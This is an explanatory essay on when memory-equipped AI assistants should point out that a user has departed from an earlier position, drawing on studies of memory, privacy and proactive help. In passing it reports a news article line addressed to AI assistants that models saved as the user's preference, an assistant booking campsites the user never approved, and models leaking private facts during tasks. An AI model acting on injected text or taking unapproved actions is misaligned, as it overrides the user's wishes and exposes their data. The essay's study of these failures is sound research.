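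Even when a product keeps the original conversation, the assistant may correctly notice a mismatch but cite the wrong part of the history. *PRAGMA* (2026) tested cases in which a user's assumption conflicted with their chat history. With one memory system, making the model list inconsistencies before replying raised its score for handling the mismatch from 70 to 93, but its score for using the right evidence from the history rose only from 46 to 62.

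If the original is gone, the note might justify asking "Is this for the web shop?" in example A, but it isn't enough evidence to say "You said you opposed rent control."

### Who said it, and when

An assistant's memory can include positions the user never took. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The simulated user ignored this and asked, "When does my passport expire?" LangMem, a toolkit that adds memory to assistants, still stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks and cited a choice the user had made as an example. When the user later asked to buy another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking, and one said it was acting "per your preference".

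Suppose that in the February conversation, too, the assistant had made the point about builders and the user had moved on to something else. If the assistant later flagged the essay as a contradiction, it would be holding the user to an argument the assistant had made.

Text from other people can also end up in the record as the user's opinion. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) had models summarize a local news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time. In another test, a user mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Three of the five models recorded this in every run, and one of the resulting notes advised "gentle, reassuring language", though the user had not asked to be treated differently.

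Each stored position therefore needs a label showing whether the user stated it, accepted it when the assistant suggested it, or pasted it from elsewhere, or whether a model inferred it. These labels help, but models don't always follow them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* also describes an assistant that suggested booking campsites automatically, which the user never agreed to. When the researchers labelled this as a suggestion the user hadn't accepted, DeepSeek and Qwen went back to asking for confirmation, but Gemini still made the booking.

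A stored opinion should also keep the date of the message in which the user expressed it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) gave small language models an outdated note and a tool that returned the correct answer. The models were right at least 98% of the time without the note. With it, they sometimes followed the note instead of the tool, and the larger ones did worse when the note looked more recent. A memory system that rewrites its summaries overnight could accidentally cause the same problem if it stamps a February opinion with June's date.

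### Scope and conditions

The user's February message was about strict rent caps in a city short of housing. Suppose the essay is about limiting yearly rent increases for existing tenants, with new buildings exempt. The worry about builders hardly applies to that policy, so a person could hold both views without having changed their mind.

Memory systems often lose track of which setting a preference applies to. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether personal assistants remember how people want to be treated in different settings. Storing memory in files helped an assistant track changes in a preference over time, but didn't help it tell two contexts apart, so it applied preferences from one in the other. Someone who wants blunt comments on work documents may then get blunt comments on a wedding speech. If they object, the assistant may mistake the objection for a contradiction.

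Mao and colleagues found a similar effect when the follow-up questions moved to a different subject from the original claim. Models still relied on the claim in 43.4% of runs if they had saved it, compared with 17.8% if they hadn't.

*MemConflict* distinguishes three kinds of conflict between statements. In a *dynamic* conflict, a later statement replaces an earlier one, as when someone moves house. In a *static* conflict, a later statement contradicts a fact that can't have changed, such as where someone was born, so the system should keep the earlier statement. In a *conditional* conflict, the statements differ in scope and both are true under different conditions, as when someone drinks coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

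The researchers built four years of monthly conversations for each of twelve invented users, averaging about 2,350 turns per user. They inserted similar facts about the users' friends and relatives as distractions. They questioned six memory systems, all run with a small OpenAI model. For static conflicts, they also checked whether a system recognized that the history contained incompatible statements.

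| Memory system | Dynamic: correct answers | Static: correct answers | Conditional: correct answers | Static: recognized the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 71% | 25% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 16% | 21% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 84% | 20% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 84% | 24% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 77% | 15% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 24% | 7% |

LangMem was the best at following changes but the worst at retaining the conditions on a preference. A plausible reason is that a system that readily replaces old information will treat "milk in the evening" as an update to "coffee in the morning". It would likewise treat the two rent policies as a change of mind.

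The last column matters most for flagging contradictions. Memobase answered 42% of the static questions correctly but recognized the contradiction in only 7% of cases. An assistant can answer a factual question correctly if it happens to retrieve only the right statement, but it has to notice both statements to flag a contradiction. With only about 17 static questions per user, small differences between the systems mean little, but none of them came close to recognizing contradictions reliably.

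### Changes since then

The user may have explicitly dropped the old position. If they wrote in May, "I've come round to rent control", the February message is out of date and there is no contradiction to flag.

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that records such relationships. The system stores each statement with its source and date and never overwrites earlier ones. When a later statement replaces an earlier one, the system links them with the label "supersedes". If two statements disagree and nothing shows which one holds, the label is "conflicts with". When a request brings up one statement, the system follows these links in both directions and retrieves the linked statements too. A search for "rent control" that found the February message would also find the one from May.

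This distinction is close to what an assistant needs to decide whether to speak. "Supersedes" usually means it should say nothing and use the new position. "Conflicts with" means it doesn't know which position holds, so it might ask when the answer affects the task. A new request shouldn't be labeled "supersedes" merely because it is newer, or the Sunday call in example B would replace the resolution.

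Ordinary memory systems often miss half of such a pair. Xiang and colleagues tested five of them on questions that depend on several related memories, and three of the five failed to retrieve everything relevant in 58 to 62% of cases. Retrieving everything is not enough either. When the models had every relevant memory and the researchers told them to reconsider them before answering, average accuracy fell slightly, from 50.5% to 48.9%. With a small open model, *EvoMemState* averaged 59.9 across four test sets, which is still far from reliable but clearly better than the 53.6 of the best competing system.

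*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents also ignore current information they have retrieved. In 55 episodes, the correct latest value was among the memories the agent had retrieved, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

Changes that users never state are harder to detect. Suppose the user mentioned in May that they had started work at a tenants' association. That makes it less likely that they still oppose strict caps, but they might, since people can work for an organization without sharing all its views.

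*HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape et al., 2026) tests whether models can infer changes of this kind. It uses six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. Events in the users' lives changed some of their preferences, but the users did not restate them. One user, a restaurant owner, liked emotional support in the form of stories, but after announcing that she was running for city council, she preferred step-by-step plans. The models then had to choose which of five replies suited her now. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly in 52.8% of all cases, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the old one more than a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected from choosing at random among the four wrong answers.

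These results probably exaggerate how badly models infer changes in people's lives. Human annotators reached only 56 to 64%, even by majority vote, which suggests that many questions were ambiguous. For example, it isn't obvious that running for office makes someone want plans instead of stories, and the "step-by-step" reply that counts as correct begins by telling her to picture the Liberty Bell. Models also did only 2.7 percentage points worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty came from something else. The tendency to choose the old preference is better evidence, because all 25 models showed it and it persisted with a much shorter history.

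Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) reports that, across nine models and 27,720 questions, models registered only 2.2 to 13.3% of the changes that events implied, while people registered 93.3%. Accuracy rose by 52 percentage points when the researchers presented the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but models then started to override preferences that users had stated outright. An AI wrote this summary, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the effect of presentation is anywhere near that large, a low score on such a test is weak evidence of how an assistant will behave in a real chat.

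All these measurements may also go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared in newer models. Most of those findings were about abilities that older models lacked.

To flag a contradiction, an assistant needs to do less than Li and colleagues asked of their models. It only has to notice that the new job makes it doubtful that the user still holds the February opinion on rent control, and so avoid presenting that opinion as current. It doesn't have to work out what the user thinks now.

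Relying on outdated memory can be worse than having no memory. *When Memory Lies* (2026) placed GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in a simulated environment where some squares were deadly and its map was out of date. When the model relied on the map, it reached its goal in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%. With no map, it reached its goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. An accurate check that removed outdated entries before the model used them raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points in the harder settings. A mistaken reminder about rent control would do far less harm, but the mechanism is similar, because a specific old note can draw a model away from better current evidence.

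A developer should mark doubtful positions and keep them rather than delete everything old. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that removing a current fact needed for the answer did substantially more damage than keeping an outdated one. Keeping doubtful positions is especially important for resolutions, because people make them to last.

When the user does say that they have changed their mind, the assistant should edit its saved note. If it only replies "Understood", it may bring up the old opinion again later. Mao and colleagues compared two ways of withdrawing a claim, using one model. In Hermes-Agent, later reliance on the claim fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took it back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user asked the assistant to correct or delete the note.

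### Essays, role-play and hypotheticals

People write many things they don't believe, which can mislead an assistant about a past position or a present request. The February message might have been a line for a character in a play, or part of an exercise, like the mock investments that Grush's assistant later took for real holdings. *HabitusMem* (2026) gives the example of a gift, which reveals little about the buyer's own taste. An assistant that stored the purchase as a preference might see a contradiction when the buyer chooses something different for themselves.

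*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memory can cause assistants to give bad answers, concludes that assistants must track whom a memory applies to as well as what it contains. This also applies to drafts. If a user writes speeches for a politician, the opinions in them are the politician's, and an assistant that stores them as the user's will find false contradictions whenever the user changes employer.

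In example C, the user is probably not contradicting themselves, because asking for an essay doesn't assert a position. The assistant can see this from the request alone, so it makes sense to check the request before searching months of old conversations. If the user is asking for an argument, a script or a what-if, the assistant can usually write it without checking further.

A small change in wording could make the old message relevant. Suppose the user asks for a letter to the local newspaper that begins, "As someone who has always supported rent control". The user would be making a public claim about their past, and the February message is evidence against it. They may have forgotten that message, since people are poor at remembering opinions they have since changed. If the assistant has found the original and confirmed that the user wrote it sincerely, a brief mention could spare them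 embarrassment.

### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms if real departures from a user's past positions are rare. Suppose 1,000 requests touch on something in a user's record, and 50 of them are real departures the user hasn't noticed. The other 950 include requests that only seem to contradict the record, deliberate changes of mind, and requests that fit the record.

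The check's *sensitivity* is the share of the 50 real cases it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of the other 950 in which it correctly raises no flag. If both are 90%, the assistant raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. Raising specificity to 98% cuts the false flags to 19, which makes 70% of the flags correct. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would help far less, because the assistant would catch all 50 real cases but still raise 95 false flags, and only 34% of its flags would be correct.

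The proportion also depends heavily on the kind of request. The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the number of real cases.

| Real unnoticed departures per 1,000 requests | Flags that are right, 90% specificity | Flags that are right, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 69% | 92% |
| 50 | 32% | 70% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer shouldn't apply one rule to every kind of request. Code that doesn't match the database recorded for a project might belong in the top row, since people copy from tutorials and forget which system they are using. Essay requests belong in the bottom row or below it, because people rarely ask for an essay by mistake.

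A sensitivity of 90% may also be optimistic. The best system in *MemConflict* recognized about a quarter of the static contradictions. An assistant that caught only a quarter of the 50 real cases would raise 12 or 13 correct flags and 19 false ones, even with 98% specificity.

Most of the checks in this section work by raising specificity. Raising it from 90% to 98% removes four of every five false flags. An assistant might achieve this by reading the original message, comparing conditions and looking for later changes. Stricter checks will also discard some real contradictions. If they reduced the correct flags from 45 to 35 while leaving 19 false ones, 65% of the flags would still be right. The user would get ten fewer useful reminders and 76 fewer mistaken ones. That is a good trade in a conversation about rent control, but it may not be when a database is about to lose orders.

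## Checking that the record may be used: privacy and permission

It can be wrong for an assistant to mention a contradiction even when the contradiction is real and the record is accurate. Suppose a user types at one in the morning, "I never want to manage people again. It's making me ill." Three weeks later they ask for help with a self-assessment for work that says they hope to lead a larger team. The words in the record are the user's own, and nothing suggests they have changed their mind. Yet if the assistant replies, "In October you said that managing people was making you ill", many users would feel that it had broken a confidence, even though it only repeated what they had told it.

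### Privacy as appropriate flow

*Contextual integrity*, a theory developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum, explains this complaint better than equating privacy with secrecy does, because nobody can leak a secret to the person it came from. Nissenbaum writes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Patients describe symptoms to doctors and tenants disclose their finances to landlords without losing any privacy, because social norms allow both. A landlord who obtained information about a tenant's symptoms would breach those norms.

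Each norm has five parts: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*. "In confidence", "with consent" and "required by law" are all transmission principles. Comparing the two conversations part by part shows what changed.

| Part of the flow | Late-night chat | Reply during the work task |
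|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The user | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | The user, and anyone who can see the screen or the logs |
| Type of information | A health complaint and a private doubt | The same, now evidence about fitness for a job |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to let off steam | Unasked, to check a work document |

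For Nissenbaum, breaking an established norm counts against a new practice but doesn't settle the matter. She then asks whose interests the practice serves, how it affects values such as autonomy, and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality supports the purpose of medical care because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. A late-night chat also has a purpose, which is to let people say things they may not mean the next morning. It serves that purpose less well if the assistant later quotes those things back to them at work.

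The theory is harder to apply when the user is alone on a private account, because assistants with memory are too new to have settled norms and the recipient has hardly changed. The main change is in how the user's earlier words are used. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded by a colleague's proposal to add use as a parameter. Still, a reply that only the user can read seems closer to tactlessness than to a serious breach of privacy.

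Some users object even then. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One kept conversations about nutrition and mental health apart in Gemini, but when they asked for somewhere to have dinner with a friend, Gemini replied that the suggestion didn't fit their diet. Two participants judged such reminders by their relevance, and one of them also wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using and why. But relevance can't be enough, because the late-night remark is highly relevant to the self-assessment and the user may still not want to see it there.

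### Shared screens, shared accounts and employers

The breach becomes serious when other people can read the reply. Pursuit describes how its author, a doctor, asked an assistant about a child's rash while at his clinic. The assistant answered, then asked whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. That question was harmless, but the assistant could as easily have brought up something he wouldn't want a patient to read. A blind participant in Taheri and colleagues' study keeps replies private by reading on a braille display with the phone's screen and speech turned off, but few users can hide their screens as well.

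The same participant uses a sibling's paid ChatGPT account. On a shared account, a flag that begins "You said" may address the wrong person, which would make the flag false and reveal to one sibling what the other had said. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who may see a memory before the model receives it. That is safer than telling the model to be discreet, because a model can't repeat text that was never in its context window. But the product can't identify which sibling is typing unless each has a separate profile.

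Employers can often export or search conversations held on company accounts. If an assistant in a work conversation points out that the user has contradicted something they said in a personal chat, it copies the old remark into a log that the employer can read. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants had told an assistant about their disability. When the company that made the assistant quickly rejected them for an internship, they wondered whether it had looked at their chat history. There is no evidence that it did, but a user who worries about this has good reason to keep work and private life in separate accounts. Assistants should keep the two apart by default, even though they will then miss some real contradictions.

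Models can't yet be trusted to make this judgement themselves. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles, each with more than a hundred facts, and tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord. A fact could be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. Leading models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld for a task. When the researchers told the models to be careful about privacy, they tended to share everything or nothing. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% among agents doing office tasks.

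Both studies tested what models tell other people on the user's behalf. Sharing private information with others is a more serious mistake than reminding the user of it, and newer models may do better. But training could also make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned (trained further) to be helpful may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application without being asked. A developer who trains an assistant to mention past positions should check for the same effect.

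### Positions the user never stated

Assistants also infer things from what users say. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants makes media about blindness and believes that ChatGPT inferred from it that they were blind. In a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, retold by Nissenbaum, a priest mentions at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. Anyone who hears both remarks can work out that the guest admitted a murder, though neither remark reveals this on its own.

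An assistant may have years of a user's remarks. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) proposes a test for secrets that an agent could piece together from separate sessions. Suppose a user has asked about Lent recipes and the times of Mass, and the system has stored "is a practising Catholic". If the user now asks for help planning a secular wedding, they are not contradicting a position they ever expressed. Flagging a contradiction would only reveal what the system had concluded about their faith.

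Taheri and colleagues suggest that assistants show users such inferences and let them confirm or discard them. A settings page would be a good place for this, because asking in the middle of a conversation could expose the inference to anyone nearby. One participant was also uncomfortable with profiling questions.

### Health, faith and politics

Assistants' saved memories often contain sensitive material. In the ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues examined, 54% of the users with saved memories had at least one entry in the categories that European law protects most strictly, which include health, religion, political opinions and sex life. Of those entries, 61% concerned health, while politics and religion accounted for one or two per cent each. These figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 73% of the time.

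The danger of flagging a contradiction can depend on where the user lives. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine women worried that the government could obtain conversations about reproductive health, including abortion. One imagined someone noticing that a person in Texas had looked it up. If an assistant told a user in that position that she had once ruled out abortion, it would create a new dated record of both her old view and her present question. The benefit would likely be small, because she would already know that she was reconsidering.

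Banning every mention of health would go too far, though. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's gluten allergy when recommending restaurants, which nearly everyone would want. An allergy is a fact about the body, and mentioning it doesn't hold anyone to an earlier opinion. An assistant can warn about allergies but not comment on whether a user has kept a vow to give up alcohol, unless the user asked it to.

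### Facts about other people

Suppose a user wrote in March, "My sister is leaving her husband, so I've decided not to lend them money." In June the user asks for an email offering the couple a loan. The user may well have forgotten the decision, but quoting the whole sentence would put the sister's secret beside a draft addressed to her husband. Contextual integrity distinguishes the person who shares information from the person it is about, which explains why the user's permission isn't enough here. The assistant can leave out the separation and say, "In March you decided against lending them money."

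Assistants can also record facts about other people as facts about the user. One participant in Taheri and colleagues' study, who did research for clients, found that an assistant had listed employers they had never worked for. A flag based on such a record could reveal one client's business while the user was working for another.

### Deleted records and requests for silence

Some users delete memories to influence how an assistant treats them. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) describes people with AI companions who said they removed conversations to shape what the AI "knew" about them. If a user deletes the note about hating management, the original chat may survive, along with any summary that drew on it. If the assistant later quotes from either one, the user learns that the deletion didn't work. *From Rights to Runtime* proposes "cascade erasure", in which deleting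 an item also removes whatever the system derived from it, and the user gets a receipt.

A user who says "Don't bring that up again" may want the assistant to keep taking the fact into account without mentioning it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) separates keeping, using and mentioning information for this reason. To follow the request, the product has to store a note about what it shouldn't mention, and that note should say as little as possible. "Don't raise past career decisions" is enough, whereas "Don't mention that managing people made the user ill" preserves the remark the user didn't want brought up.

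### Asking permission can give the secret away

Asking permission to mention a past statement can itself disclose private information. From "May I mention what you said about your health in October?", anyone reading the screen can learn that there was a conversation about health. A vaguer question, such as "Something you told me in private bears on this. Shall I show it?", still reveals that a relevant private statement exists. If the assistant asks only when it has found a conflict, the question also reveals that the statement conflicts with the document.

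Permission works better when the user gives it before any particular memory comes up, for example by choosing once which subjects the assistant may raise. A product could also put the same "check against my past decisions" button under every reply, whether or not there was anything to find. This would protect privacy, because an onlooker would learn nothing from the button and the user could press it later in private. But users who had forgotten a decision would seldom think to press it, so their contradictions would often go unmentioned.

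An assistant's reply can reveal a little about a memory even without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a reply which memories the model had received. In one example, the researchers' method did better than chance on a memory that the reply never discussed. A colleague glancing at a laptop won't be able to do this, but if a secret could get someone fired, the safest course is to keep the memory out of the context window.

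### Do people say less when an assistant may quote them?

If users expect an assistant to quote them, they may stop confiding in it. Cox, Lee and Ooi tested a similar idea in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023). For three weeks, 169 people recruited through a university had a weekly chat with a chatbot about flossing. In later weeks, the chatbot quoted their earlier answers word for word, paraphrased them, or referred to the previous conversation only in general terms.

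People whom the chatbot quoted were more worried than people in the last group that it was collecting too much information about them. This was the only one of six privacy measures that showed a statistically significant difference, and average concern was low throughout. Both groups wrote answers of about the same length. In interviews with 15 participants, some called verbatim quotation "creepy" or said it was "guilt-tripping" them, yet all 15 ranked last the chatbot that never referred to their answers. Ten preferred paraphrase and five preferred exact quotation, including some who trusted their own words over a chatbot's version.

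People's comfort with a chatbot that remembers them may depend on what they discuss first. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) asked 127 people about loneliness in one session and hobbies in another. One chatbot introduced itself as a stranger that would forget the conversation, the other as a companion that would remember it. When the loneliness session came first, people felt less comfortable opening up to the companion than to the stranger (5.2 out of 7, compared with about 5.9). When the hobbies session came first, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the companion.

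The companion's users also wrote shorter answers about loneliness, averaging 73 words against 86, but this could easily be chance. They rated themselves just as honest, though almost everyone claimed to be very honest. So the evidence shows some discomfort but no clear loss of openness. Both experiments consisted of a few short chats, and neither chatbot told people that they had contradicted themselves, which might put them off more. Some of the people Taheri and colleagues interviewed already hold back. One uses ChatGPT without an account so that it can't build a profile of them. Seven others welcomed memory because it saved them from repeatedly explaining their disability.

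### What the law requires

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to the company running the assistant. Loomba and Leong point out that saved memories usually sit in searchable storage much like an ordinary database. The company can therefore find and change an entry, which would be far harder if the information were stored in the model.

Users have a right to a copy of their data, which is how Dash and colleagues' participants obtained their ChatGPT histories. They can also have inaccurate data corrected, but a change of mind doesn't necessarily make an old record inaccurate. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers are personal data but that candidates can't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers afterwards. By similar reasoning, the record "In February the user opposed strict rent caps" stays accurate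 after the user is persuaded otherwise, while "The user opposes rent control" does not. Loomba and Leong add that in California, inferences used to profile a consumer are also personal information, so the right to correct can cover what a system concluded as well as what the user typed.

Users can ask a company to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on, though there are exceptions. Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Data protection and privacy risks* that companies must use data in ways that match people's reasonable expectations. What a company tells users about an assistant's memory partly determines whether someone who confides in it at night expects to see the remark in a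 work document.

None of this forbids an assistant from reminding users of their past positions, even tactlessly. Showing people their own data is close to the purpose of the right of access. The legal risks come mainly from the data the company must keep to flag contradictions, and from who else sees the flags.

The EU's data protection supervisor and the British, Spanish and Turkish regulators all published papers on AI agents between November 2025 and March 2026, according to Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*. Parts of these papers apply to reminding users of what they said, though none is mainly about that. The British paper, the ICO's *Tech futures agentic AI*, lists among its concerns purposes that companies define too broadly, unintended inferences about sensitive matters, and the concentration of personal information in assistants.

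The Spanish guidance is the AEPD's 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* says no other European authority has matched its depth. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidance calls for strict retention periods, for separating memory by activity, case or user, and for keeping an organization's memory separate from a user's. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* says it also recommends switching memory off for high-risk subtasks.

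Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the regulator's warning against keeping data "just in case". This warning is the hardest to reconcile with flagging contradictions, because a system that stores every opinion in case the user later contradicts it does almost exactly what the regulator warns against. A developer could defend keeping the decisions in a software project until the project ends, but would struggle to justify keeping every remark about rent control.

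### Controls for the user

When Taheri and colleagues discussed a "remember this?" switch on each message with eight people, four turned down this obvious control. One explained that they couldn't say in advance when a fact would matter. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from liked the idea. For past positions, that record should show the original wording, date and source.

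When a user corrects an entry, the assistant should offer at least two choices, one for a false record and one for a change of mind. It should delete a false entry along with everything derived from it. A user who has changed their mind might want to keep the old position as history or delete it.

Entries should also expire. One participant wanted to be able to tell an assistant to forget a project once it was finished, and proposed a one-year limit for everything else. The project rule would suit the PostgreSQL decision, which matters for as long as the shop uses that database. A resolution could expire on a date the user chooses when making it.

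Restricting memories by topic lets users stop unwanted remarks without losing useful memories. Another participant, who receives disability benefits, wanted an assistant to stop repeatedly warning about the loss of those benefits but to keep the rest of its memory. Users should also be able to restrict memories by context, so that nothing from personal chats appears in work tasks.

Flags need their own switch, separate from memory. Otherwise, someone who is tired of them has to choose between putting up with them and losing the dietary notes that make recipes useful. Flags could reasonably be on by default for project decisions and off by default for health, faith, politics and relationships. These defaults matter more than the number of settings, since the participants who managed their assistants' memory most actively were also the most technically expert, and one complained that the controls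 were "quite buried". A link beside each flag could open the memory entry behind it, where the user could correct it, delete it or turn off flags about it.

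## Deciding whether to speak, and what to say

Even after an assistant has checked that a user has departed from an earlier position and that it is allowed to use the record of that position, the change may not be worth mentioning. Any remark takes time to read, and it may be mistaken or unwelcome. A developer needs a way to weigh these drawbacks against the trouble the remark could save the user.

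### A simple rule

The rule below is an illustration, not an established standard. The assistant speaks when

p × B > (1 − p) × C + k

where p is the chance that the user has really departed from a past position without noticing, B is the benefit of a correct flag, C is the cost of a false one, and k is the cost of interrupting, which the user pays either way. B, C and k need a common unit, such as minutes of the user's time. Solving for p gives a threshold: the assistant should speak if p is above (C + k) / (B + C). If a correct flag would save far more than a false one would cost, even a small chance of a real lapse is enough.

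This way of reasoning predates language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described LookOut, a 1999 program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether they wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each of the four combinations of whether the user wants help and whether the program acts. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants help, and they cross at the threshold for acting.

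The assistant can also ask whether the user wants help. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but if the user does want help, asking first is worth less than simply helping. Asking is therefore best when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to want help.

The thresholds also depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, and a missed chance to help matters more when they are in a hurry. Someone repairing a shop's checkout at midnight is both absorbed and rushed, so it isn't obvious whether their threshold should be higher or lower.

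### The three examples in numbers

All the values below are invented, and the costs and benefits are in minutes.

| Request and possible remark | p | B | C | k | p × B | (1 − p) × C + k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: MongoDB code; mention that the shop uses PostgreSQL | 30% | 60 | 2 | 0.25 | 18 | 1.65 | Speak |
| B: Sunday call; state the March resolution | 10% | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 3 | 9.25 | Stay silent |
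| B: Sunday call; ask whether Sunday suits | 10% | 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.15 | Speak |
| C: Rent-control essay; state the old opinion | 2% | 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.15 | Stay silent |

Suppose that in example A, three out of four mix-ups fail immediately and take five minutes to fix, while the fourth takes four hours. A correct flag then saves the user about an hour on average. A false flag wastes the fifteen seconds it takes to read and also makes the user less likely to read the next one.

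The Sunday call has two rows because the rule applies to a particular remark, and changing the remark changes the numbers. The user probably remembers the resolution, so p is low. If the user has knowingly dropped the resolution, hearing the assistant state it may feel like a reproach. A neutral question avoids this but helps less, since a user who has forgotten the resolution may just answer that Sunday is fine.

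Some of these inputs are easier to estimate than others. A developer can time how long people take to read a remark and ask programmers how long such mix-ups take to repair. The value p is the share of flags that are right, as in the earlier base-rate calculation. A developer could estimate it from users' replies, although people sometimes agree with a false record. For the Sunday call, B and C are little more than guesses, because nobody knows how many minutes a free Sunday is worth to this user or how much they would resent a reminder.

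The accuracy of the guesses matters more in some cases than in others, though. In example A, the database, the threshold is under 4%, so the assistant should speak even if the real probability is an eighth of the estimate. In example C the threshold is 35%, far above any plausible value of p for an essay request, so the assistant should not speak. The neutral question about Sunday has a threshold of 6%, so we can't settle that case with the rule, because lowering p from 10% to 5% would reverse the result.

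This calculation can also go wrong if a developer applies it mechanically. B has to be a benefit that the user would recognize. Otherwise, a developer who thinks people work too much could assign an enormous value to free Sundays and use it to justify nagging. Privacy should be a separate limit, not a term in the calculation, because no amount of saved time entitles an assistant to reveal a health complaint on a shared screen. If the user said "Hold me to this", p should be the chance that they still want the reminder, whether or not they have forgotten the resolution.

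### When the estimates are poor

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more elaborate rule for assistants that offer help unprompted. The more likely the user is to need help, the less certain the assistant has to be that they will accept it. If missing a chance to help is four times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should offer help at a 50% chance of need only if the chance of acceptance is at least 33%. At a 10% chance of need, the chance of acceptance must be at least 71%.

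The researchers tested this on 233 recorded stretches of coding, writing and everyday computer use. When older general models were only told to offer help, about half their offers were unnecessary (52% for GPT-4o and 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). For a small model trained with the researchers' method, the figure was 23%. However, when they tested thresholds without the rest of the system, a fixed cut-off of 50% did better than the formula because the estimates of need were unreliable. The fixed cut-off scored 81 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and unnecessary offers, while the formula scored 70.

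A developer whose estimates are poor might do better with crude defaults, such as having the assistant mention database mismatches but not contradictions in essays. Whether users accept reminders is a doubtful guide to when the assistant should remind them of their resolutions, because the user who most needs a reminder may be the most likely to dismiss it.

Assistants can also underestimate p because they fail to notice the conflict. For *PACE*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) wrote 3,249 requests for invented users, each with about 2,000 stored facts. Some requests were harmless. Others, such as booking a restaurant whose fixed menu doesn't suit a companion's diet, conflicted with facts scattered through the record. Given all the facts about a user, GPT-5.4-mini reached the right verdict for the right reason on 91% of the harmless requests but only 56% of the conflicting ones. Giving it only the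 relevant facts raised its score on the conflicting requests to 77%. The models tested were small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better. Still, an assistant that finds no conflict shouldn't tell the user that a request fits their earlier decisions.

### What users of AI companions objected to

Hearing from people who have received bad reminders makes it easier to guess the harm they do. *Before Bringing It Up* reports interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. The first six interviews were exploratory and led to a focus on memory. The other eight covered particular times when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought up something about the user.

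One of the eight had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion still reminded them to avoid cold drinks. "He does not respect my current choice," they complained. Another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if they were okay, because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. But users also disliked having to repeat themselves. One praised the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?", which referred to a shared activity without announcing that the companion remembered it.

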